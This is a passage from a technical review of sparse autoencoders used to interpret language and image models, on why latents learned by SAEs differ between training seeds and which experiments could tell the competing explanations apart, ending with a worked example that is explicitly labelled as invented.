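where $r$ is the reconstruction error, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, $\lambda$ is here a small constant that keeps the inverse well behaved, and $\alpha$ goes from 0 (ordinary squared error) to 1. Raising $\alpha$ could lower the unstable share, at a large cost in explained variance. This fits the idea that some latents are unstable because ordinary squared error barely registers the difference between one choice and another. The cost is partly built in, since explained variance is itself based on ordinary squared error.

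### Whether L1 or TopK SAEs agree more

Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They measured agreement by the average cosine between matched decoder directions:

| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

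Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. P-Anneal SAEs are trained with a sparsity penalty that starts as L1 and gradually becomes more like L0.

The studies that favour L1 all used GPT-2. On that model, Paulo and Belrose found that ordinary and gated L1 SAEs overlapped more between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Braun et al. and Leask et al. also found high agreement between L1 SAEs on GPT-2. Song et al. tested Pythia and Gemma. The best sparsity rule may depend on the model, but the studies also differ in how they trained their SAEs.

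Dead latents are probably part of the reason, because they lower the average. Song and colleagues report more of them in their L1 and JumpReLU SAEs than in their TopK and gated ones. If live latents agreed as well as those in TopK SAEs, about half the dictionary would have to be dead for dead latents alone to explain the low L1 score on Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues' L1 SAEs can't have had many dead latents, because dead latents would almost never reappear in another run and only 0.3% to 0.6% of the latents were unstable.

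The two groups also trained their L1 SAEs differently. Gerasimov and colleagues fixed every decoder direction at length 1, while Song and colleagues let the lengths vary and multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Dorrell proves that the two versions have the same optimal solutions, apart from scale, so if this difference affected agreement, it did so through training rather than by changing the optimal solutions.

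The choice of settings may also have mattered. For L1 on Pythia, Song and colleagues report the setting with the strongest of the six penalties they tried, so an even stronger penalty might have raised agreement further. JumpReLU is especially hard to compare because Song and colleagues trained it with an L0 penalty, while Gerasimov and colleagues describe theirs as including an L1-style term.

In Song and colleagues' own results, gated SAEs agreed nearly as well as BatchTopK SAEs, even though gated SAEs use an L1-style penalty on whether latents fire. An L1 penalty is therefore not always associated with low agreement.

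In Song and colleagues' small synthetic experiment, TopK recovered the true features far better than L1, but this may not settle the matter either. The synthetic features took both positive and negative values. An L1 SAE with a ReLU needs two latents to represent each such feature, and it had only one per feature. The TopK encoder in their theory allows negative activations. If the encoder in the experiment did too, the comparison partly tested whether an SAE can represent negative values.

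Even if one rule clearly gave the most consistent features, that would not show that it finds the features the model uses. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gives essentially the same directions every time, but few researchers would take this consistency as proof that a model computes with them. Song and colleagues themselves say that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness.

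### What each architecture assumes

Sparsity is only one of the assumptions built into an SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every encoder also reflects an assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space, and that this assumption determines which concepts the SAE can detect.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on every activation to one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. Without biases, an activation's length doesn't affect which TopK latents fire, so a TopK latent can't distinguish two concepts whose vectors point in the same direction and differ only in length. A ReLU latent with a suitable threshold can, by firing only on the longer vectors.

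A fixed $k$ also can't suit both a concept that varies along ten dimensions and one that is either on or off, because the first may need more latents. Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs fail to recover concepts when they ignore differences in the concepts' dimension or when no flat boundary separates the concepts. They designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both problems, and Bhalla and colleagues later included it in their comparison.

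These assumptions are the same in every run of a given architecture, so runs don't necessarily disagree when the model's structure violates them. For example, all the runs could miss the same concept. Runs would differ if the SAE used several latents to cover a concept that doesn't fit the assumptions, and many arrangements of those latents worked about equally well. Hindupur and colleagues' argument is therefore a strong reason to expect differences between architectures but only an indirect reason to expect differences between seeds.

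### Setting L0 wrongly

The number of active latents (L0) is also an assumption. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE with the wrong value learns the wrong features. If L0 is too low, the SAE mixes features that tend to occur together, because the mixture gives a better reconstruction than the true features would.

For example, suppose two perpendicular features each have strength 1 when present. Among inputs with at least one of them, 40% have only the first, 40% have only the second and 20% have both. An SAE with two latents and $k=1$ can use only one latent per input. If the latents match the features exactly, the SAE loses one feature whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.2. Tilting the first latent 22.5 degrees towards the second feature increases the error on inputs with only the first feature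 but reduces it much more on inputs with both, so the average falls to 0.117.

Tilting the second latent instead gives the same error, and no other arrangement has a lower one. The wrong $k$ therefore makes two wrong dictionaries equally good, and the starting weights determine which one a run learns. But if the first feature occurred alone less often than the second, tilting the first latent would give a lower error than tilting the second, and every well-trained run would learn the same wrong dictionary.

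Even when runs reach different solutions here, the usual comparison would not detect the difference, because the first latent from one run has a cosine of 0.92 with the first latent from the other, well above the threshold of 0.7. A wrong L0 would produce latents with no counterpart only if it mixed more features or mixed them more heavily.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that too high an L0 also leads to mixed features. The three diagonal latents are a simple case, because they reconstruct perfectly only if the SAE is allowed to use two latents where one would be enough. This could be one reason TopK SAEs become less stable as $k$ rises.

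Song and colleagues varied $k$ on synthetic data with 40 features, eight of them active at a time. The learned features matched the true ones best at $k=8$, and the match fell steeply below that value and more gently above it. However, the data had only eight dimensions, and almost any eight directions can produce any vector in that space if negative activations are allowed. The true dictionary then had no advantage in reconstruction at $k=8$, so the result may not carry over to larger spaces.

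Song and colleagues suggest using agreement between runs to choose $k$ for a real model. On Pythia-160M, their TopK SAEs agreed most at $k=20$, the smallest value they tried. Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs were also most stable at their smallest value, 32. Yet Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. If they are right, choosing $k$ by agreement could make the features worse while making the runs look more reliable. Song and colleagues acknowledge part of this risk. They warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean $k$ is too small and all the runs have found the same incomplete set of features.

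## Which experiments would separate the explanations

The four explanations can all be true at once, and one can cause another, so few experiments can confirm one by ruling out the rest.

### How the explanations depend on one another

A mismatched objective can cause an SAE to tile a curve. Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Four latents, one at each end of two perpendicular axes, reconstruct every point exactly. At angle $\theta$, two of them fire, and their activations $|\cos\theta|$ and $|\sin\theta|$ sum to an average of $4/\pi \approx 1.27$. With a fine tiling, one latent fires at each point with an activation close to 1. Tiling therefore cuts an L1 penalty by about a fifth, and in a TopK SAE it frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. If the penalty counted the whole plane as one unit, tiling would not reduce it, and there would be no tile borders to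 differ between runs.

Compound latents arise in the same way, since a single "blue square" latent replaces two others. In both cases, the objective rewards a dictionary that differs from the model's features, and several such dictionaries score almost equally well on the data. Tiles or compounds are therefore not evidence against a mismatch between the objective and the model's features. The local minima explanation depends less on the others, because training could stop short of the best dictionary even if every feature were a single fixed direction, neither curved nor nested.

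Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, separate these questions formally. They prove that an SAE trained on a random part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same dictionary as the data grow, if four conditions hold:

- Both runs minimise the same objective.
- The loss on the sample approaches the loss on all possible data.
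- Training approaches the best dictionary for the sample.
- Only one dictionary is best, apart from reordering.

Ties violate the last condition, local minima violate the third, and too little training data violates the second. Too little data is easy to mistake for either of the other two problems. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues found that 2% of latents after 5 million training tokens, and 29% after 50 million, strictly matched those of a 500-million-token run. Any test below therefore needs repeating at two training lengths.

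### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Arbitrary cuts or axes | Compound and nested features | Local minima | Mismatched objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare losses | Equal or nearly equal | Nearly equal | Unequal, at least for the affected latents | Lower than with the true features |
| Follow a path between runs | Flat | Barrier between equal ends | Unequal ends | Depends on the ties it creates |
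| Compare the lowest-loss runs | No extra agreement | Little extra agreement | More agreement | Agreement, if any, on the wrong latents |
| Change the data density | Borders settle at gaps in the data | Common combinations get a latent in every run | No specific change | No specific change |
| Read co-activation | Ordered ranges, or joint firing in a shared plane | One latent falls silent where another fires | No consistent pattern | Pattern changes with the sparsity rule |
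| Plant known features | Curved or planar features are unstable | Nested features are unstable | Plain features are unstable too | The best dictionary differs from the planted one |
| Start from a known solution | The run drifts at constant loss | The run stays | The run stays, below the loss of other runs | The run leaves the true features for a lower loss |
| Swap latents between runs | Groups swap, single latents often don't | A compound swaps for its parts | Importing the better group lowers the loss | No specific prediction |

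### Comparing the losses of disagreeing runs

This is the easiest test to run, and several studies report the numbers it needs. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M in eight runs, with one SAE per run at each of two neighbouring layers. At the earlier layer, the unexplained variance ranged only from 0.1090 to 0.1094. Yet between runs with different seeds, only 20% of decoder directions could be rebuilt from a single direction in the other run. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, report a wider range of unexplained variance, 0.1425 to 0.1467, for five small SAEs on a language model trained on children's stories.

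Such close losses suggest ties, but averaging over many latents could also produce them. If each of 16,384 latents independently had a one-in-ten chance of getting stuck in a poor local arrangement, the number of stuck latents would vary by only about 2% from run to run. If they accounted for a twentieth of the loss, the total loss would vary by about 0.1%. Two runs could therefore each have more than 1,600 stuck latents, mostly different ones, and still end with almost the same loss.

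A local comparison would be more sensitive. Researchers could replace a group of latents in one run with the matching group from another, retrain briefly, and measure the error on the inputs where the group fires. If the error falls and stays lower, the first run had missed a better arrangement. The test needs a control that gets the same extra training without the transplant. It also has to compare the full loss, because a smaller penalty can offset a larger reconstruction error in an L1 run. Nobody appears to have run this test on SAEs that differ only in seed.

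### Following the loss from one run to another

If two runs have equal losses, the dictionaries between them can show whether the tie is continuous or discrete. Researchers who study ordinary neural networks call this mode connectivity. They average the weights of two trained networks in changing proportions and look for a loss barrier, which *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) defines as the largest rise in loss along the straight line between them. For two networks $A$ and $B$ with about equal loss, one can write it as

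$$B_{\text{loss}} = \max_{0\le t\le 1} L\big((1-t)\theta_A + t\,\theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big)$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that a barrier of zero means the loss never rises above the average of the two ends.

Three small examples from earlier sections show the possible results. The losses are calculated with decoder directions of length 1 and the best activation for whichever latent fires.

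| Example | Loss in run A | Halfway | Loss in run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight latents on a circle, rotated by half a step in run B | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Two features that sometimes co-occur, $k=1$, with a different latent tilted in each run | 0.117 | 0.154 | 0.117 |
| Two features that share one latent in run A and have their own latents in run B | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |

In the first two examples, a latent has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its counterpart, so the usual comparison can't distinguish the examples, but the loss along the path between solutions differs. In the first example, the circle, the loss is flat because every intermediate rotation is as good as the ends. In the second, there is a barrier because tilting both latents a little is worse than tilting one of them fully. The third example has no barrier, but its loss stays at 1 for the first two fifths of the path before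 dropping, so a run can get stuck because small steps bring no improvement.

Harmless differences between the autoencoders, such as the order and scale of their latents, could create a false barrier. Researchers must therefore first match the latents and fix the length of the decoder directions. Retraining the encoder at each point on the path would also help, because an average of two encoders can select the wrong latents even where the averaged dictionary is good.

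Unmatched latents are harder to handle. If two latents have a cosine of only 0.10, their midpoint has just 55% of the squared length of either, so a straight path between them will probably meet a barrier whatever the cause. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that the middle of a straight line often has a severe barrier even where a curved low-loss path may exist. A barrier on a straight path is therefore weak evidence for a discrete tie unless a search for curved paths has also failed.

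Even if the loss is flat along a path, a training run may not be able to drift along it. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) found that the loss curves more sharply partway along low-loss paths between image classifiers. Training noise tends to keep a network out of such sharply curved regions. These results come from other kinds of network, and no published study appears to have measured a loss barrier between two SAEs.

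### Whether the lowest-loss runs agree more

If poor minima cause the disagreement, runs with lower losses should have found more of the same good dictionary, so they should agree more with one another. If ties cause it, the best runs should agree no more than the rest. The test needs many runs with identical settings. Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 runs would provide 4,560 pairs, enough to check whether pairs with lower losses share more latents. (The pairs overlap, so a significance test would have to shuffle whole runs rather than pairs.)

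Dead latents could produce a misleading positive result, because a run with fewer of them usually reconstructs better and has more live latents to match. A negative result would be weak evidence if the losses hardly differ, as in Li's eight runs. Researchers could widen the range of losses by stopping some runs early, but it would then be hard to distinguish the effects of poor minima from those of unfinished training.

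No published study appears to have made the comparison within one training recipe, and the closest evidence compares different recipes. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the encoder with a procedure that searches for the best activations separately on each input. Across four language and vision models, the average cosine between matched latents was 0.84, about 18% higher than the average for six types of SAE. Reconstruction error stayed at a similar level despite the higher agreement.

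The result still supports a training problem, because the objective may have allowed better dictionaries that were hard to reach with the ordinary encoder. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* found that a more powerful encoder lowered agreement on Pythia-160M. The two methods differ in more than the encoder, since Choi and colleagues also penalise similar latents that fire together and correct the shrinkage caused by L1.

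An SAE can also reach a low loss with the wrong dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* reports that SAEs with a matching-pursuit encoder, which picks latents one at a time, use the interference between features to reconstruct better without learning the true features. Agreement among the lowest-loss runs would therefore be evidence against ties in the loss, but it wouldn't show that those runs had found the features the model represents.

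### Changing the data on a known manifold

The arbitrary-cuts explanation predicts that data density affects where the borders between latents fall. If eight latents share an evenly covered circle, the position of their borders should vary randomly between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 degrees. If the activations instead form eight clusters around the circle, the borders should settle in the gaps between them. Moving the clusters and retraining should then move the borders too.

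The change in density has to be large, because a gentle slope would have too small an effect to influence training. The total number of inputs on the manifold should also stay the same, because a more common manifold would get more latents, which would change the borders anyway. Researchers can locate a border by finding the value at which two neighbouring latents fire equally strongly, then compare that value across seeds.

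Changing the data could make runs agree under more than one explanation, so agreement on borders alone would not prove that the feature is continuous. Making "blue square" more common should lead every run to learn that compound, and letting planar features occur alone more often should favour their true directions. The manipulation therefore has to fit the explanation being tested. Only the arbitrary-cuts explanation predicts that borders will follow gaps along a scale.

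Ghosh and colleagues ran a related experiment on whole data sets, comparing random samples of activations with samples chosen so that each new activation lay far from those already selected, which evens out the density. Training on the evenly spread samples gave latents with better explanations in 79% of matched comparisons, while training on random samples gave better reconstruction. If clusters determine the borders, SAEs trained from different seeds on the evenly spread samples should divide clustered manifolds less consistently than SAEs trained on random samples. Testing that would require a known manifold and several seeds for each kind of sample.

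### Reading co-activation within unstable groups

Bhalla and colleagues' Ising couplings show which latents tend to fire together and which exclude one another. For a group of unstable latents, the couplings could distinguish cases that can't be told apart from the shared subspace alone. Latents that each cover part of a scale should couple most strongly with their neighbours on it, whereas latents that serve as axes for a crowded plane should often fire together, in no particular order.

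Nested features should produce a different pattern when researchers compare two runs. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, which matches the latents in two dictionaries with the least total mismatch and can split one latent among several partners. Each latent is weighted by its share of the squared activations. Suppose run A has separate latents for "dog" and "labrador", and in run B the "labrador" latent has absorbed 30% of the "dog" latent's squared activation. In their idealised model, exactly 30% of the weight of run A's "dog" latent goes to run B's "labrador" latent, and the other 70% goes to run B's "dog" latent.

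Comparing only decoder directions could completely miss differences in when latents fire. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that latents from two SAEs can have identical decoder directions but never fire together, or always fire together but have perpendicular directions, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. If one run splits another run's latent evenly among four latents with the same direction, each of the four has a decoder cosine of 1 with the original but an activation similarity of only 0.5.

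In a whole dictionary, though, thousands of latents compete for the same partners, which makes the shares harder to interpret. TopK also makes unrelated latents look mutually exclusive, because each latent that enters the top $k$ pushes another out. A fair baseline would use random groups with the same firing rates. Bhalla and colleagues have used couplings to find groups within single SAEs, but nobody appears to have checked whether unstable groups have a typical pattern.

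### Planting curved, nested and plain features

Synthetic data allow the cleanest test of each mechanism, because researchers know the true features and can calculate the loss of the true dictionary. Published studies cover most kinds of feature separately:

| Planted features | Study | Result | Compared seeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Choi and colleagues | TopK recovery fell from 0.98 to 0.18 as features increased | Yes |
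| Plain and planar | Gerasimov and colleagues | Planar features reappeared about 25% of the time | Yes |
| Curved | Bhalla and colleagues | Capture, shattering or dilution, depending on $k$ | No |

Choi and colleagues showed that training can fail badly even without curved or nested features. They placed 3,072 to 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active on each input and all equally common. They measured recovery by the average cosine between true features and their matched latents. At 12,288 features, the TopK score was 0.18, barely above the score of about 0.14 that unrelated directions would give. Their own method recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried, so the data contained enough information to identify them.

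In the same experiments, agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the true features, at 0.90 for dictionaries. This supports using agreement as a guide to recovery when all the features are plain. On real models, agreement stayed below what the method reached on synthetic data. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may have more features, more uneven frequencies or some structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions.

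*SynthSAEBench*, the largest benchmark, already combines several complications. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes its standard version as having 16,384 features, some nested in four levels and the rest not nested. Some features are also correlated, and some are far more common than others, but none are curved. A full test would add manifolds, train autoencoders with several seeds on each kind of feature alone, and then train them on all kinds together. Bhalla and colleagues' synthetic model would be a convenient starting point because it treats a plain feature as the simplest case of a manifold.

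The mixed version matters because plain and curved features share a limited number of latents. A manifold that causes no disagreement between runs on its own could leave fewer latents for rare plain features, and different runs could then drop different ones. Researchers would also need to make the data sets equally hard to reconstruct, for example by matching the unexplained variance. Otherwise curved features might look less stable only because they are harder to reconstruct. Even if the results matched the facts about real SAEs perfectly, they would show only that a mixture can produce those facts, not that language models contain that mixture.

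### Starting from a known solution

On synthetic data, starting a run from the true dictionary can show whether training misses the true features because the objective favours other features or because it gets stuck in a poor minimum. If the run moves away from the true features and its loss falls, the objective favours something else. If the run stays and its loss is lower than that of runs started from random weights, those runs reached poorer minima. If it stays and the losses are equal, the true dictionary is only one of several that fit the objective equally well. The experiment would also show whether the true dictionary had a lower loss than the ones training found in Plascencia's failed synthetic runs, which those runs left open.

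On a real model, researchers have to start from another run's solution instead, and either use new training text or make a small random change to the weights. In a continuous tie, the dictionary should drift while its loss stays the same. If the dictionary stays in place, the result is harder to interpret, because a discrete tie, a poor minimum or a low learning rate would each keep it there. Brzozowski and Chung showed with archetypal SAEs that runs with a shared starting point may agree only because of what they had in common from the beginning.

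A variant from research on image classifiers could show when during training a run's outcome is settled. Researchers copy a partly trained network, finish training the copies with different data orders, and check whether a straight low-loss path connects their final weights. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* confirms that such paths appear once the copies separate late enough, which can be well before training ends. If SAEs behave the same way, the copies' dictionaries should also agree once they separate late enough, and unstable latents might require a later separation.

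Li compared two runs that had the same random starting weights but different data orders, as well as pairs with different seeds. For each pair, Li took a graph of how latents at one layer affect those at the next and tried to translate it from one run to the other. Restricting the second run to its own active latents lowered the score by 0.34 for the pair with the same starting weights and by 0.38 for pairs with different seeds. By this measure, changing only the data order changes which latents fire almost as much as changing the seed does. That would be surprising if starting weights fixed the outcome, and it fits the explanation that there are near ties that training noise can settle.

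### Swapping latents and measuring the effect on the model

Two latents can match in direction and still do different things when researchers use them to intervene on a model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution from the activations and recorded the change in the model's output, $\delta$. Then Li removed the matched latent from another seed's SAE instead and recorded the change $\delta'$. The error of the match, summed over a set of images, is

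$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. The share of matched pairs that passed was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches. Direction predicted poorly which pairs passed at DINOv2's sixth layer, where 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7. The five SAEs at that layer had nearly the same unexplained variance (0.104 to 0.105) and number of active latents.

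The arithmetic shows why 0.7 is too low for this purpose. Before later layers change anything, the error equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the similarity of the two latents' activations, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. If the strengths are equal, the error is at most 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.875. A pair with $c = 0.7$ can't get below 0.51, even if the latents always fire together.

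Two randomly rotated rings of eight latents always match by cosine, but by the same formula only about a quarter of random rotations would pass a swapping test. Swapping is therefore a good test for arbitrary cuts, because it could reveal disagreements about borders that cosine matching misses. If arbitrary cuts are the cause, removing the whole ring should have nearly the same effect in each run, even though removing single latents does not.

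Li tried replacing one latent with several from the other run, but did not swap whole groups for whole groups. Even a weighted sum of all the other run's latents passed the test for at most 11 of the weakly matched pairs in each setting. This counts against the simplest account of compounds, in which one run's latent is the sum of another run's parts. It is weaker evidence about tiling, because fixed weights can't reproduce a latent that fires on only part of its neighbours' ranges.

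Recombination worked better for Li's graphs on Pythia-70M. Writing each direction from one run as a sparse sum of directions from the other recovered 57% of a graph, compared with 22% for one-to-one matching. But restricting the second run to its active latents lost much of that recovery, and nearly three quarters of the loss came from excluding the 10% of inactive latents closest to the TopK cutoff. The two runs had similar directions available but differed in which ones narrowly made the top $k$. This result and the one from image models would both make sense if runs share much of their space of directions but distribute activity among them differently, though the evidence comes from two different kinds of model.

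More evidence may come from an anonymous 2026 submission that Gerasimov and colleagues cite, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*. It compares methods for matching features by the effects of removing latents and of substituting one for another.

### A worked case: ten unstable latents for years

The following case and its numbers are invented. Suppose researchers train 21 TopK SAEs that differ only in seed. In one run they find ten live latents that fire on years from 1900 to 1999. Each has a match above 0.7 in at most one of the other 20 runs, and training for twice as long doesn't change this.

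The researchers average the model's activations for each year, and these averages span about 15 dimensions. If the averages had spanned only three, differently placed borders could hardly have produced so many unmatched latents, and the researchers would have looked for another cause.

Co-activation then splits the group of ten latents. Seven fire on overlapping ranges of years, such as 1910 to 1925, and their couplings follow the order of the years. Two fire on years only in film listings. The tenth fires on 1987 and on page numbers, which never occur together with that year.

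Next the researchers transplant latents from other runs and retrain briefly. Replacing the seven range latents with another run's set changes the error on years by less than 0.1%. Replacing the two film latents with another run's latents for years in sports results also makes almost no difference. But when the researchers replace the tenth latent and a dead latent with two from another run, one for 1987 and one for page numbers, the error on those inputs falls by 3% and stays lower. The original run had missed a better arrangement, so the tenth latent is the product of a poor minimum.

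For the other nine latents, the researchers measure the loss along paths between runs. The seven range latents have a small barrier on the straight path but no measurable barrier on a curved one, so they look like a continuous tie. The two film latents have a barrier on every path the researchers try, so they look like a discrete tie.

The researchers check this by retraining on text in which years cluster around the two world wars and the late 1960s, without changing the total number of years. The borders between the ranges, which had varied by about four years between runs, now fall within a year of the same gaps. In another set of runs, they make film listings more common than sports results, and every run learns the film latents.

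Finally, they remove a single range latent and its closest counterpart from the model, which gives an error of 0.9, a clear failure to match. Removing all seven range latents and the other run's whole set gives an error of 0.1, so the two sets have nearly the same effect.

The seven range latents are therefore arbitrary cuts through a continuous feature, and the two film latents are compounds that scored only slightly better on the objective than the alternatives. Better training would fix only the tenth latent. Testing whether the objective caused the cuts requires one more experiment, using an SAE that applies the penalty once to a whole group of latents instead of once to each latent. If the seven latents disappear and a single group for years appears in every run, the penalty on individual latents caused the SAE to split the model's year feature.
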